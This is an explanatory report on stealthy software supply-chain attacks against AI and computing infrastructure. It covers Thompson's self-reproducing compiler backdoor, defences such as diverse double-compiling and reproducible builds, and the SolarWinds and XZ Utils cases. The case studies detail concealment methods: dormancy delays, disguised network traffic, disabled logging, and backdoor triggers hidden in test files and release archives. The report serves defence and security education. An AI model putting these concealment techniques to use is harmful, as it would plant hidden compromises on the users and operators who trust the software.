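# Stealthy supply-chain attacks on AI and computing infrastructure

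## Supply-chain compromise and the parts AI systems share

A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victims through a component, tool or service they trust. The attacker adds something harmful to the product, either at its maker or on its way to the customer, who then installs it. The method predates the present AI industry. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues, 2023) dates the first known supply-chain attacks on open-source software to 2010, and the best-known cases since then, SolarWinds in 2020 and XZ Utils in 2024, were not aimed at AI. AI systems are exposed to the same attacks because they consist mostly of ordinary software, much of it written by strangers, and because competing operators install many of the same components. How far one compromise could spread among these systems depends first on which components they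 share.

Suppose a company trains a vision model using a library that reads image files, and a developer of that library fixes a bug. She edits the source code, the text that programmers write, in a shared store that records every change. Her edit starts the build pipeline, the automated system that turns source code into a released program. The pipeline copies the source and downloads the library's dependencies, which are the other pieces of software it needs to run, along with the dependencies of those dependencies, called transitive dependencies. It then compiles and tests the result and packs it into a file. To release the file under the project's name, the pipeline presents a publishing credential (a password, key or token) to a package registry, a public store from which programs download dependencies, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The pipeline may also add a signature,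 a cryptographic mark that anyone can check against the signer's public key. A valid signature proves which key was used, as *Software Supply Chain Smells* (Schmid, Gaspar and colleagues, 2026) points out, but it cannot prove that the legitimate maintainer used it.

That night the company's training cluster rebuilds its software environment, and the package manager installs a newer version of the library. Installing a Python or JavaScript package can itself run code that came in the package. Nobody at the company has read the change, and if it were malicious, it would now be running beside the training data, the model weights and the passwords to the company's cloud account.

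Something similar happened to PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models. Attackers got malicious code into a nightly build, the version the project releases every day for testing, without needing to change PyTorch's own source code. They exploited the rules Python's installer uses to decide where to fetch a dependency. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, add that the malicious package, torchtriton, took the name of one of PyTorch's internal dependencies on the public registry, and that it stole login keys and environment variables from the machines of people who ran the standard install.

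### The layers of an AI system

The cluster in the example depends on chips, firmware and drivers as well as downloaded libraries. Firmware is software stored in a device, and it runs before or beneath the operating system. Like a Python package, it has makers and updates, but an operator sees much less of it. Above the firmware is the driver, which the operating system uses to control the chip. On Nvidia's chips there is also the CUDA layer, which programs use to send calculations to the chip. Few companies design AI chips and Nvidia's are the most widely used, so operators with little else in common often run the same drivers and CUDA libraries. An operator that runs on Google's own chips uses a different stack and would not be affected by a problem in Nvidia's.

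The software that runs the cluster sits above the drivers. A container image bundles a program with nearly everything it needs, so that it behaves the same on any machine, and a system such as Kubernetes or Slurm assigns jobs to machines. Many teams start from a ready-made image instead of assembling one. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives the example of Nvidia's NGC catalogue, where the training jobs and serving systems that inherit from an image change together when Nvidia patches it.

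The training framework, usually PyTorch or JAX, comes next. It carries out the calculations that turn a dataset into weights, the numbers that determine what a model does. Operators share datasets and weights much as they share programs. Few organisations train large models from scratch. Many others download finished weights, often from the Hugging Face hub, and adapt them, so a great many models can be derived from one set of weights. Nobody keeps a full list of these models. When the Stanford Internet Observatory found illegal images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion image-text pairs, no software linked the dataset to the models trained on it. Cesarano and Monperrus cite this case to show how hard a recall would be.

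AI frameworks that seem different can also share code. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examines how projects fetch and load models, and finds that calls that look specific to one framework often end in the same small set of underlying functions. A weakness in one of these functions would affect every framework that uses it, as would a repair, so they are a good place to focus defensive effort.

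The parts that face users are at the top. An inference server, such as vLLM or Ollama, loads the weights and answers requests. A gateway puts many model providers behind one address, so it usually holds the keys to all of them. Attackers published a backdoored release of one gateway, LiteLLM, early in 2026. Agent tools let a model read files, query databases or run commands, often through servers that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes much of the software around deployed models as new, quick to change and often run outside hardened environments.

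Of these layers, operators most clearly share the drivers and CUDA, the operating system and cluster software, and the base images and PyTorch. Popular open weights and inference servers are common among operators who serve open models, but a company that trains and serves its own model may use neither. Gateways and agent tools vary more between operators, and each private dataset belongs to one owner.

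Cesarano and Monperrus measured part of this by assembling a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, with at least one for every job from data collection to monitoring. They included a project only if they found a first-hand source for its use in production. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. Together, the projects and their dependencies contain about 392 million lines of code, with nearly four lines in dependencies for every line in the projects. The projects themselves contain 82.6 million lines, of which 51 million are in the shared substrate (containers, cluster software, build systems, monitoring).

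These figures show how much an operator takes on trust. They are weaker evidence of how much operators have in common, because the stack is a composite, no single company necessarily runs all of it, and the study did not count how many organisations run each part. The count is also less complete for the lower layers. Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace transitive dependencies for components written in C and C++, and their graph omits dependencies that a program loads only at run time, including GPU drivers. It also excludes chips and firmware, so coverage is poorest for the layers with the fewest makers.

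### What counts as a planted compromise

Some official definitions of a software supply-chain attack are broader than others. CISA (2021), the US cybersecurity agency, describes an intruder who gets into a software vendor's network and alters the product before the vendor sends it out. That describes SolarWinds well, but it fits XZ Utils poorly because XZ Utils was a volunteer project with no vendor's network to enter. *Software Supply Chain Attacks*, from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence, covers both cases because it refers to "deliberate acts" against the supply chains of software products, including their dependencies. The word "deliberate" excludes problems that nobody planted, which people regularly call supply-chain attacks too.

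Log4Shell is the usual example. It was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool inside a very large number of Java programs. In late 2021 it emerged that an outsider could run code on a machine by getting Log4j to record a certain kind of text. Markey (2025), in *How Many Cyber Threats Are Lurking in Your Supply Chain?*, lists Log4j beside SolarWinds among the most notorious supply-chain attacks, but in the same passage calls it an exploited vulnerability. The second description is right, because the flaw was a mistake by Log4j's own developers. MOVEit, a commercial file-transfer product, is a similar case. In 2023 an extortion group found an unknown flaw in it and stole files from organisations that ran it, without tampering with the product.

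To exploit an accidental flaw, an attacker must still reach each vulnerable machine, and owners can protect themselves by quickly installing the newest version. Planted code comes in the newest version, so the attacker doesn't have to reach each machine, and owners who update promptly get the code first. Removing it may not be enough, because it may already have copied keys or let someone in.

Reading the code will not always show whether a flaw was planted or accidental. Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) note in *Backstabber's Knife Collection* that malicious and vulnerable code can be identical, differing mainly in the developer's intent. For example, an attacker can deliberately remove a permission check and make it look like carelessness. Conversely, ENISA (2021), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found cases in which a supposedly deliberate flaw turned out to be a bug.

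Attackers also publish look-alike packages, whose names are close to those of popular ones, and wait for people to mistype. Bagmar and Saraf found the name tdqm, a misspelling of the progress-bar library tqdm, in more than 960 dependency lists on GitHub, though they treat that count as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Every later installation from such a list repeats the mistake. Bagmar and Saraf also cite an experiment by Nikolai Tschacher that recorded 45,334 installations of look-alikes across three registries in two weeks. These attacks harm people who install the look-alike, but the project they meant to install remains intact, and installations that use the correct name are unaffected. ENISA does not count such cases as supply-chain attacks, because nobody compromised a supplier. Many researchers do, which raises the published totals.

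An attacker who breaks into a victim's systems directly does not need to compromise a supplier. Yang and colleagues describe inference servers that their owners leave open to the internet without a password, so that a stranger can use the expensive chips, copy or poison the models and, with some tools, run commands on the host. Such attacks are common enough that *OllamaDrama* (2026) studies them with decoys. If the server's owner also makes software for others, though, the same break-in may be the first step in a supply-chain compromise of that software's users.

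### How researchers classify the attacks

Ohm and colleagues built the first of the two classifications that later work relies on most. They searched security advisories and research blogs for malicious packages and identified 469, excluding researchers' own demonstrations. Registries generally delete such packages on discovery, so the team searched mirrors and archives and recovered the code of 174, published between November 2015 and November 2019. They used these packages and published descriptions of possible attacks to build two attack trees, diagrams with the attacker's goal at the root and the different ways of reaching it as branches. One covers how malicious code gets into someone's dependencies, and the other covers when and under what conditions it runs.

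Attackers used a look-alike name for 61% of the 174 packages. The second most common method was infecting an existing package. In 56% of the packages, the malicious code started during installation, so the overnight install in the example above would have been enough to trigger it.

Both percentages count packages, and attackers publish packages in batches. Ohm and colleagues grouped 157 of the 174 packages into 21 clusters with common code or dependencies. The largest cluster held 36 packages, which appeared in two bursts of less than half an hour each. The collection may therefore represent about forty separate campaigns. It also over-represents packages that survived in archives. The team recovered 37 of 41 known packages from RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, but only 109 of 374 from npm. The 61% is good evidence that look-alikes were the easy and frequent method of those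 years, but it doesn't measure how much harm each method did.

*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) extended the attack tree for inserting code from 19 attack vectors to 107, after a review of 183 scientific works along with blogs and incident reports. *SoK* (2024), a survey of defences, treats the result as the state of the art. The tree's first level sorts attacks by how far the attacker interferes with an existing package. The attacker can build an unrelated new package, imitate the name of a trusted one, or subvert the trusted one itself. The last branch is by far the largest, and it divides by stage (source, build or distribution) and then by the system or person the attacker exploits.

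The examples below come from Ladisa and colleagues and from SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, a list of known cases published with an industry framework for build security.

| Branch of the tree | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New package from scratch | Creates a product and advertises it | SpySheriff claimed to remove spyware and was itself malicious (a commercial product, but the pattern is the same) |
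| Name confusion | Publishes under a name close to a trusted one | "dajngo" for the web framework django |
| Subversion at the source | Changes the code that the developers keep | An intruder on the PHP language's own source server added two malicious changes |
| Subversion during the build | Alters the program while it takes shape | XcodeGhost, a doctored copy of Apple's programming tools, infected the apps that developers built with it |
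| Subversion in distribution | Replaces or diverts the finished file | An intruder with leaked credentials uploaded a malicious file to the store from which users of Codecov, a testing tool, downloaded it |

The PyTorch case belongs in the last row because the attackers exploited the installer's search order and didn't touch PyTorch's source or build. Other attacks span several rows. The tree's branches are alternatives, so tracing a chained attack means returning to the root for each new compromise. For example, an attacker may compromise a programming tool, use it to compromise a developer, and then compromise a second product through that developer. Attackers reached LiteLLM this way, through a compromised dependency in its build pipeline.

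Seventeen specialists assigned attack vectors to the tree's first-level branches before seeing the whole tree. They agreed with Ladisa and colleagues in 234 of 311 placements, and 12 of the 17 thought the tree was complete. The often-repeated figure of 94 real-world incidents may include weaknesses that nobody exploited. Ladisa and colleagues use that phrase in their abstract, but their results describe the 94 as "real-world attacks or vulnerabilities". The 2023 version of their tree has 117 vectors.

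The tree leaves out two kinds of threat that matter for AI. It covers only attackers who start as outsiders, including those who talk their way into a maintainer's role, so it omits dishonest employees. SLSA includes an insider case, in which a contractor to the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap used his access to redirect funds to himself. The tree also covers only malicious code in open-source projects, which leaves out altered chips and most of what can go wrong with a dataset or a set of weights. Newer schemes fill some of these gaps. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists 22 types of supply-chain threat to AI, seven of which concern model files and their formats.

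Dividing attacks by stage has worked well for ordinary software because each stage gives the attacker a different trade-off between reach and concealment. Code planted in the source reaches everyone, including users who compile the program themselves, but any reviewer can read it. Code added during the build reaches only those who download the finished program, but most users do, and the addition is much harder to find in a compiled file.

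## Why clean source code does not prove a clean program

A compiler, which is itself a program, translates source code into machine instructions, and users install and run the resulting file, called the binary. A reviewer who reads every line of the source will therefore miss any code that exists only in the binary. Discarding the binary and compiling the source again does not always remove such code, as two US Air Force officers explained in 1974.

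Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation*, looked for weaknesses in Multics, an early time-sharing operating system. They observed that a backdoor (a hidden function that gives its planter access or control) is invisible when it exists only in a binary, but that the next recompilation removes it. An intruder could avoid this by altering the compiler to add the backdoor whenever it compiled a sensitive part of the system. The compiler was itself written in PL/1, the language it compiled, so it could also add the alteration to every new copy of itself. Karger and Schell thought this would cost perhaps five times as much as the simpler backdoors, which they priced at under $4,000. They added that even several hundred times their figures would be a nominal sum to a foreign agent.

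The history site Multicians notes that the idea took up only a few lines of the report. It became famous ten years later, when Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a working version.

### Thompson's compiler

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) built up to the attack in three stages. He began with the old puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. His program could also include any amount of extra material, which it would copy along with the rest.

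The second stage showed that a compiler can pass on information that its source no longer contains. C programmers write some unprintable characters as a backslash and a letter, and Thompson's example was "\v", the vertical tab. A compiler that doesn't yet support this symbol can't compile source that uses it, so the programmer first writes the character's numerical code, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles that. Because the new binary supports the symbol, the programmer can then replace the number with the symbol in the source. After that, the source no longer contains the number, and each compiler gets it from the compiler that built it.

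In the third stage, Thompson used the same inheritance to plant a backdoor. He altered the C compiler so that when it recognised the source of the Unix login program, it produced a version that also accepted a password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that recognised the compiler's own source and put both alterations into the new binary. After compiling this version once and installing it, he could delete the alterations from the source. The source of both programs was then clean, but the installed compiler still put both alterations into every new compiler it built from that source.

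Accounts differ on what happened next. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that Thompson used the compiler on another group at Bell Labs, that the group never detected it, and that the compiler never left the company. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes that relays forum posts, a colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. The notes say that colleagues then rebuilt it from assembly language, which unintentionally stopped it from passing on its hidden code. This second account is third-hand, but such an attack could plausibly fail this way.

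Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics that he could no longer identify. An annotated copy of the lecture identifies it as the Multics evaluation.

### What the argument establishes

The argument needs three premises:

1. The computer runs the binary, while the reviewer reads the source.
2. What the binary does depends on the source and also on every tool that processes it on the way.
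3. Such a tool can add behaviour that is absent from the source, and a tool that helps to build its own successor can pass the addition on.

Inspecting source code, including the source of the tools, is therefore not enough to establish what a binary does unless there is a separate reason to trust the tools that processed it. Thompson concluded more broadly, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," but his premises do not support that. They show only that one method of checking fails when used alone. Other methods may still work, and the premises give no reason to suspect any particular compiler. Source review is also still useful, since many attackers put their code in the source.

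The second premise covers more than compilers. Thompson also mentioned assemblers, loaders and the microcode inside processors, and the premise applies to the compilers that convert neural networks for a particular chip too. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, tested this on NixOS, a Linux distribution (an operating system assembled from thousands of packages). They tampered with one copy of strip, a routine utility that removes unneeded information from finished programs and does not read source code. The change spread to each later copy of strip, even though those copies were built from unmodified source. It also reached almost every binary in a complete graphical installer, and no package failed to build.

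This attack avoids a weakness in Thompson's version. A malicious compiler has to recognise its own source, so a large enough rewrite could stop the backdoor from reproducing, though without exposing it. Wheeler thought an attacker could compensate by planting several triggers, the conditions that activate the hidden behaviour. The tampered strip tool doesn't need them because it works on finished files, whatever their source looks like. However, Malka and colleagues assumed the attacker had already completed the hardest step, getting the altered file into the small set of ready-made programs from which NixOS builds everything else. In place of a harmful payload, they used one that only printed a message.

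### Checking one compiler with another

If the suspect compiler rebuilds itself from its published source and the result is identical, that proves little, because a corrupted compiler can reproduce itself perfectly. Examining the binary directly is impractical for a program that large, and Thompson had also subverted the tool that programmers would have used to examine it.

Henry Spencer proposed a better check in a short 1998 posting, and David A. Wheeler developed it into a method he called diverse double-compiling. The method, described in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005), uses a second compiler unrelated to the suspect one. Let A be the suspect compiler's binary, s its published source, T the second compiler, and c(s, X) the binary produced by compiling s with compiler X.

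1. Compile s with A and confirm that the result is identical to A. This is a control: if A cannot reproduce itself, the later comparison will mean nothing.
2. Compile s with T, giving a new compiler, B = c(s, T). B will not match A byte for byte, because T translates differently, but it should behave as A is supposed to behave.
3. Compile s again, this time with B, giving C = c(s, B).
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

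The equality under test is therefore

c(s, c(s, T)) = A.

The comparison works even though different compilers produce different binaries from the same source. Two C compilers will turn a program that adds 2 and 2 into different instructions, but both versions will print 4. Here the program is itself a compiler, so its output is another binary. B and a clean A are two translations of the same source, and given the same input they should produce the same output. A never runs in steps 2 and 3, so it cannot interfere. If A contains something that s does not, C will lack it and the comparison will fail.

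Wheeler's dissertation extends the method to compilers built by a different compiler, such as an earlier version of themselves. The first step then compiles the source of that parent compiler, s′, and the equality becomes c(s, c(s′, T)) = A.

The test assumes that T implements the language in the way s requires, and that the compiler s describes always gives the same output for the same input. The tester must keep the settings and libraries that affect the result fixed, and needs a reliable way to obtain and compare the files. Most importantly, T and the machine it runs on must not contain a hidden function that affects this particular compilation. T can be slow, have bugs that don't affect this compilation, or even be malicious towards other programs. For the strongest test, Wheeler recommends a T that no version of A has compiled, or one that predates A.

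If the files match and the assumptions hold, A corresponds to s, so the binary contains nothing hidden from someone reading the source. The source may still contain a backdoor, but reviewers can now find it by reading. A match applies only to the binary tested, so another copy of the same compiler could still be corrupt. A mismatch shows that A has been altered or that one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

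Wheeler's first trial produced a mismatch with an innocent cause. He tested tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger GCC as T, and after much searching traced the difference to two defects in tcc. One made it choose longer instructions than necessary, and the other left two bytes of junk beside some stored numbers. Once he had patched both, the files matched. The trial showed that the procedure works, but it could not have exposed a backdoor inserted by GCC, because GCC had also built the first tcc in his test chain. The dissertation also gives a formal proof and reports that the method was applied successfully to GCC and detected a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

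Even a trustworthy T may be impractical for everyday use, because it may be slow or unable to compile much beyond s. If people used T for everything, an attacker would also only have to corrupt T, whereas defeating the comparison requires corrupting both compilers. Most users don't need to run the test themselves, since Wheeler suggests that trusted organisations do it and publish fingerprints of the binaries that pass.

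### Builds that anyone can repeat

The same kind of comparison is useful for ordinary programs. A build is reproducible if anyone who runs it from the same source and tools gets bit-for-bit identical output. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), a study of an Android app repository, notes that this is stricter than being able to build the program again. *No Snake Oil* (2026), on checking Python packages, traces the idea to Thompson's attack.

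Most software did not originally produce identical files when rebuilt. *Kettle* (2026) lists the usual causes: compilers write the time into the file, parallel jobs finish in varying order, and linkers record the folder where the program was built. None of these changes what the program does, but each makes an untampered rebuild differ from the original, which can hide real tampering. According to *Lila* (2026), members of Debian, a major Linux distribution, launched the Reproducible Builds project in 2015 to remove such differences.

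If a build is reproducible, users don't have to trust the machine that made the file. If an intruder alters a program on the maker's build server, as happened at SolarWinds, anyone who rebuilds it from the published source on a clean machine will get a different file. A provenance attestation (a signed statement of which source and build pipeline produced a file) still requires users to trust whoever made the statement. Repeated builds do not detect Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, because they will all get the same corrupted file. Diverse double-compiling can detect the attack in that case, but it needs reproducible output to work.

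Debian has made much progress towards this. In May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks new packages that cannot be reproduced from entering the next release, code-named forky, and also blocks existing packages whose reproducibility has worsened. Gevers added soon afterwards that there would be exceptions.

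By June 2026, the Reproducible Builds project had reproduced 36,485 packages in Debian forky for standard PC processors, or 95.4%. Another 3.3% built but with different output, and 0.9% did not build. An earlier count by the same project gave 91.1% for Debian's unstable branch, where new versions arrive first. Only 4.0% of packages in that branch built with different output, and much of the shortfall came from packages that failed to build or lacked a dependency.

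These figures come from a stress test and don't measure how many of the files on users' machines someone has independently rebuilt. Debian runs a separate service for that, which uses the recorded conditions of the original build to try to recreate the file that Debian shipped. Gevers concedes that some people call this the easy version, but argues that it is the one that matters to users. In 2025 van Baal-Ilić reported on Debian's news feed that over 95% of the release then in testing was reproducible, and pointed readers to the service and to a tool for checking the packages on their own machines. Even at a high percentage, a single component that nobody can reproduce breaks the guarantee for whatever depends on it.

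### Starting from a program small enough to read

Every compiler needs an earlier compiler to build it, so a distribution has to start from some binaries it did not build, which Malka and colleagues call the bootstrap seed. The seed for NixOS contains roughly twenty programs, including a C compiler, a C library and a command shell. NixOS uses them to build its tools from source, then rebuilds some of those tools with the new ones, until the finished system no longer refers to the seed. The experiment with strip shows that this is not enough to guarantee a clean system, because the alteration had already moved into the new tools.

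Full-source bootstrapping shrinks the seed until a person can check it by hand. A tiny program that converts typed numbers into machine instructions is enough to build a simple assembler. Developers use that to build a basic C compiler, then an old version of GCC, and eventually a current one. GNU Guix, a distribution much like NixOS, announced in 2023 that its packages could be traced back to a 357-byte program. The build still needed a running Linux kernel and a prebuilt copy of Guile, the language of Guix's build scripts, and these large binaries were not built from the seed.

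A small seed shifts the work of reviewing to the source code of every step built on it. In what Wheeler calls a pop-up attack, someone adds self-perpetuating code to one version of a compiler's source and removes it from the next. Reviewers who read only the first and last versions will find nothing, yet the final binary may be corrupt. A full-source bootstrap relies on a long chain of old compilers, and it is safe from this attack only if somebody has reviewed the source of each one.

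### What has happened outside the laboratory

In 2015, XcodeGhost, a doctored copy of Apple's Xcode tools, put malicious code into apps whose source was clean. Developers use Xcode to build apps, not to build Xcode, so the doctored copy could not reproduce itself through their work. A developer who installed a genuine copy and recompiled the same source would have got a clean app.

The Induc virus, discovered in 2009, came closer to Thompson's design because it spread by itself. It infected installations of Delphi, a programming language and its tools, and an infected installation then put the virus into every program it compiled. When such a program ran on another developer's machine, it could infect the copy of Delphi there. Wheeler writes that Induc modified the compiler itself, but antivirus analyses at the time located the change in a standard library file that Delphi adds to the programs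 it builds. Either way, unlike Thompson's design, Induc did not depend on a compiler recognising and re-infecting its own source.

That last element, a backdoor that survives a rebuild from clean source, is publicly known only from demonstrations such as Thompson's and the NixOS experiment. The lack of known real cases is weak evidence that none exist, because the attack leaves nothing in the source and few people have run the comparison that would reveal it. When Wheeler published his method in 2005, he found no public evidence that anyone had tried it. Attackers may also have had little reason to build such a backdoor. As long as most users install binaries that nobody has independently rebuilt, an intruder can get the same access by altering the finished program once, on the machine that builds it.

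## How a compromise stays unnoticed

After altering a product, an intruder has to avoid being noticed by different people at different stages. Reviewers read changes to the source code. Customers check an update before installing it, usually by verifying its signature and sometimes by trying it on a test machine. Once the product is running, monitoring tools record which programs start and which addresses they contact, and administrators look for anything unusual. If someone becomes suspicious, investigators search those records to find out what happened and which other machines are affected.

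A compromise is stealthy at a given stage (review, installation, operation or investigation) if the people checking at that stage cannot use the evidence they normally have to tell the altered product from a clean one. An attack can therefore be well hidden from one group and obvious to another. For example, a look-alike package may contain plainly malicious code because its author expects nobody to read it.

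*An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead divides such attacks into the attacker's steps: picking a project, joining it, hiding the harmful code and activating it on the systems of people who use the project. This is a good way to judge which projects an attacker would choose, but it doesn't cover what happens after the code runs. In the three cases below, much of the concealment affected what investigators could find afterwards.

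### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors its customers' networks. An Orion server often holds logins for the machines it monitors, which makes it a valuable target. The US government has attributed the SolarWinds attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

According to SolarWinds's timeline, the intruders were inside its network by September 2019. They tested a harmless change to Orion that autumn and prepared the real backdoor in February 2020. Customers received updates containing the backdoor from late March, and the intruders removed their tool from the build machines in June. Nobody identified the backdoor until December 2020. SolarWinds's chief executive later said that the first access might date from January 2019. The dwell time, which is the time between an intruder's first access and discovery, was therefore between 15 and 23 months.

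The intruders altered Orion's code only during builds, so its developers would have seen no change in the source they kept. CrowdStrike, a security firm that investigated for SolarWinds, found that a tool on the build server waited for an Orion build to start, replaced one source file with an altered copy, and restored the original when the compiler had finished. Before replacing the file, the tool checked that it was the version the intruders expected, because a mismatched copy might have broken the build and prompted an engineer to investigate.

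The build pipeline then signed the finished file as usual. The signature was valid because SolarWinds had produced and signed the file, so customers who verified it before installing had no reason to hesitate.

After installation, the backdoor did nothing for 12 to 14 days. Few customers test an update for that long, and by then an administrator who saw something strange was less likely to connect it with the update. FireEye, the security firm that exposed the attack, reported that the backdoor also looked for security software and avoided running alongside certain products. It made its network traffic resemble the Orion Improvement Program, through which Orion normally sends usage data to its maker, and stored what it learned in Orion's own configuration files.

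The backdoor also let its operators choose among the victims. It first sent DNS requests, each containing the name of the victim's network in encoded form. The operators could read the name and decide whether to continue, and in most cases they did not. They installed other tools on the networks they wanted. Microsoft found that they prepared these tools differently for each machine, so a defender who found one could not search for copies. They also switched off event logging before working by hand and switched it back on afterwards.

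Counts of SolarWinds victims are confusing unless they separate exposed systems, which received the malicious component, from exploited systems, which the attackers went on to use. SolarWinds told US regulators in December 2020 that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed an affected version. In May 2021 it estimated that the attackers had used the backdoor to break into fewer than 100, and said the larger figure included customers who had downloaded the update but never installed it, and others whose servers could not reach the internet. On the company's figures, the attackers exploited roughly one exposed customer in 180. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies across the whole espionage campaign, but a CISA official said that around 30% of the campaign's victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds.

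This restraint helped conceal the compromise, because each exploited network gives someone another chance to notice it. Staff at FireEye, one of the exploited customers, became suspicious when someone registered a new phone to an employee's account, and they traced the intruder back to their Orion server. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had noticed strange traffic from an Orion server earlier, in May 2020. The department had asked SolarWinds for help, but the company's engineers could not find a vulnerability in their source code, which did not contain the malicious code.

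### XZ Utils

The XZ Utils attacker got into the project by volunteering. XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that Linux package installers and the Linux kernel rely on. For years, one unpaid developer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it.

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins on 29 October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch, followed by others. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began to complain on the mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were waiting too long, and a "Dennis Ens" joined in a month later. Kumar wrote that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, "lost interest or doesn't care to maintain anymore". Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. By the end of June he was calling Jia Tan practically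 a co-maintainer, and by the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code directly.

The complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox infers from the complainers' behaviour that they were probably fake identities meant to make Collin hand over control. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, analysed 1,020 code changes, 307 mailing-list messages and the project's GitHub records, and found no direct link between the accounts.

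Przymus and Durieux also found that Jia Tan did a lot of real work. Most of it was documentation and translation, which built up a record of activity without attracting much scrutiny. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code, answered users' questions and moved the project to GitHub, becoming its owner there. Only eight of the changes were malicious, all of them in 2024. They conclude that a maintainer could hardly have told Jia Tan from an enthusiastic and capable volunteer.

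Some of the apparently routine work removed obstacles to the backdoor. Google runs a free service, OSS-Fuzz, that feeds open-source programs unusual input to expose errors. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how Jia Tan became the project's contact for this service in March 2023. A few months later, Jia Tan asked the service to turn off one of the project's features during testing, citing a technical incompatibility. Another newcomer, "Hans Jansen", had just contributed that feature, and the backdoor later depended on it. An automated check labelled the request ready to approve because it came from a listed maintainer with a history of contributions.

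#### The archive and the repository

Jia Tan added the harmful code to the XZ Utils public repository as test data. A compression library needs damaged and unusual files to check that it handles them properly, and the project already had a folder of them. Jia Tan added two more that contained the backdoor in scrambled form. Yan and colleagues explain that reviewers rarely catch this because they get no readable comparison of the old and new versions when someone changes a file of this kind. Cox dates the addition to 23 February 2024, while Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit to 22 January.

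The two files did nothing by themselves. The instructions for unpacking them were in a build script that appeared only in the release archive, the packed copy of the source that distributions download, and not in the repository. GitHub makes such archives automatically from the repository, but XZ Utils also offered ones that the maintainer prepared and uploaded by hand. These hand-made archives normally contain extra build files, so a difference from the repository was no reason for alarm. Collin, under his username Larhzu (2024), confirms in *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan created and signed the affected archives, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, and that the code that triggered the backdoor was never in the repository.

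A careful reader of the repository could have noticed that no test used the new files, but would not have found a working backdoor. If everyone had started from the same archive, a reproducible build would not have exposed the backdoor either. According to *Build Code is Still Code* (2026), the attack also relied on the build having free access to the test files. If the build had run in separate, isolated phases, the unpacked code could not have reached the library.

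According to *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), the script was also selective, acting only on Linux for standard 64-bit PC processors and only when someone was building a Debian or Red Hat package. A researcher who downloaded the archive and compiled it in the ordinary way would have got a clean library. Freund thought the packaging condition was probably meant to hinder investigators.

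#### One private key

The target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use XZ Utils, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to report its start-up to systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux machines. The modification adds a systemd library, which loads XZ's library. The backdoor therefore reached OpenSSH through an indirect dependency that OpenSSH's developers had not chosen. Distributions that did not make the modification, such as Arch Linux, were not exposed to this part of the attack.

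On an affected server, someone with the right private key could run commands without logging in, while everyone else would get an ordinary OpenSSH server. Securelist's *XZ backdoor*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky, adds that each command had to be signed with that key and worked on only one server. This meant a researcher who recorded a command could not replay it to find other infected machines. The backdoor could also suppress the log entries that the attacker's logins would normally leave.

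These restrictions prevented other criminals from using the backdoor and drawing attention to it. They also prevented defenders from identifying infected servers by sending them the attacker's commands, so defenders would have had to examine the software on each machine.

#### Half a second

The backdoor was less well hidden while it ran. Within ten days of the first release, Red Hat's developers saw errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks programs for memory mistakes. Jia Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March and replaced the two test files the next day, saying the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 followed. Meanwhile, the systemd developers had accepted an unrelated change that would stop their library from loading XZ's, and so cut the backdoor off from OpenSSH. Hans Jansen reappeared and urged Debian to adopt the new version quickly. Cox mentions speculation that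 the coming systemd change made the attacker hurry, which might explain the errors.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was using Debian's unstable branch when he noticed that remote logins were taking a lot of processor time. A login attempt that the server was bound to refuse took 0.299 seconds with the old library and 0.807 seconds with the new one. The backdoor caused the delay by searching slowly through the program's memory at start-up. The delay disappeared when he started the server by hand, and the backdoor also stayed inactive under some debugging tools. He first suspected Debian's package, then found that the original release was at fault, and published his report on 29 March 2024.

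People could download the first bad version for just under five weeks. In that time it reached mainly test and pre-release versions of Linux distributions. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which the attacker used the backdoor. After the discovery, Collin went through nearly three years of Jia Tan's changes. The makers of Ubuntu delayed a test release by a week to rebuild all its packages, because they could not rule out that the backdoor had affected other packages during the build.

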